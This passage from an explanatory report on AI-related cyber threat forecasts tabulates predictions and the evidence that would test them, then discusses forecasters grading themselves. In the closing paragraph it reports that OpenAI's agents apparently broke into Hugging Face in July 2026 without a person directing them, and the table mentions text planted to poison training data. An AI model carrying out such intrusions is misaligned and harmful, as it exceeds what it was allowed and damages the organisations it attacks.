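| Attacks become more autonomous and better hidden | Google, in Post Today | Investigators still find people directing most attacks, and automated ones stay easy to spot |
| The trade in stolen access shrinks if the best models become much cheaper | The formula | Prices fall sharply and the trade keeps growing |
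| States turn to insiders and stolen weights if distillation becomes harder | The formula | Providers block most distillation, and developers simply stop copying |
| Influence operators target web search more than training | The formula | A developer traces false answers, given with web search off, to text planted for training |

Some of these tests are much better than others. Victims of LLMjacking receive bills, and prices are public, so a change in that trade should be visible within months. But a year without a known theft of model weights would show very little.

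Forecasters may also judge their own predictions generously. Fortinet reviewed its predictions for 2026 and concluded that events supported its view that cybercrime is becoming more automated and specialised. That is probably true, but a prediction of more automation was unlikely to be wrong. The NCSC's warning about prompt injection extends into the next decade, so it could still prove right even if there were few such attacks in 2027.

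Precise forecasts can go out of date quickly. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* reports that the NCSC thought a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" was unlikely before 2027. OpenAI's agents arguably carried one out in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them. One unlikely event does not prove the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume attackers will need human experts for much longer.
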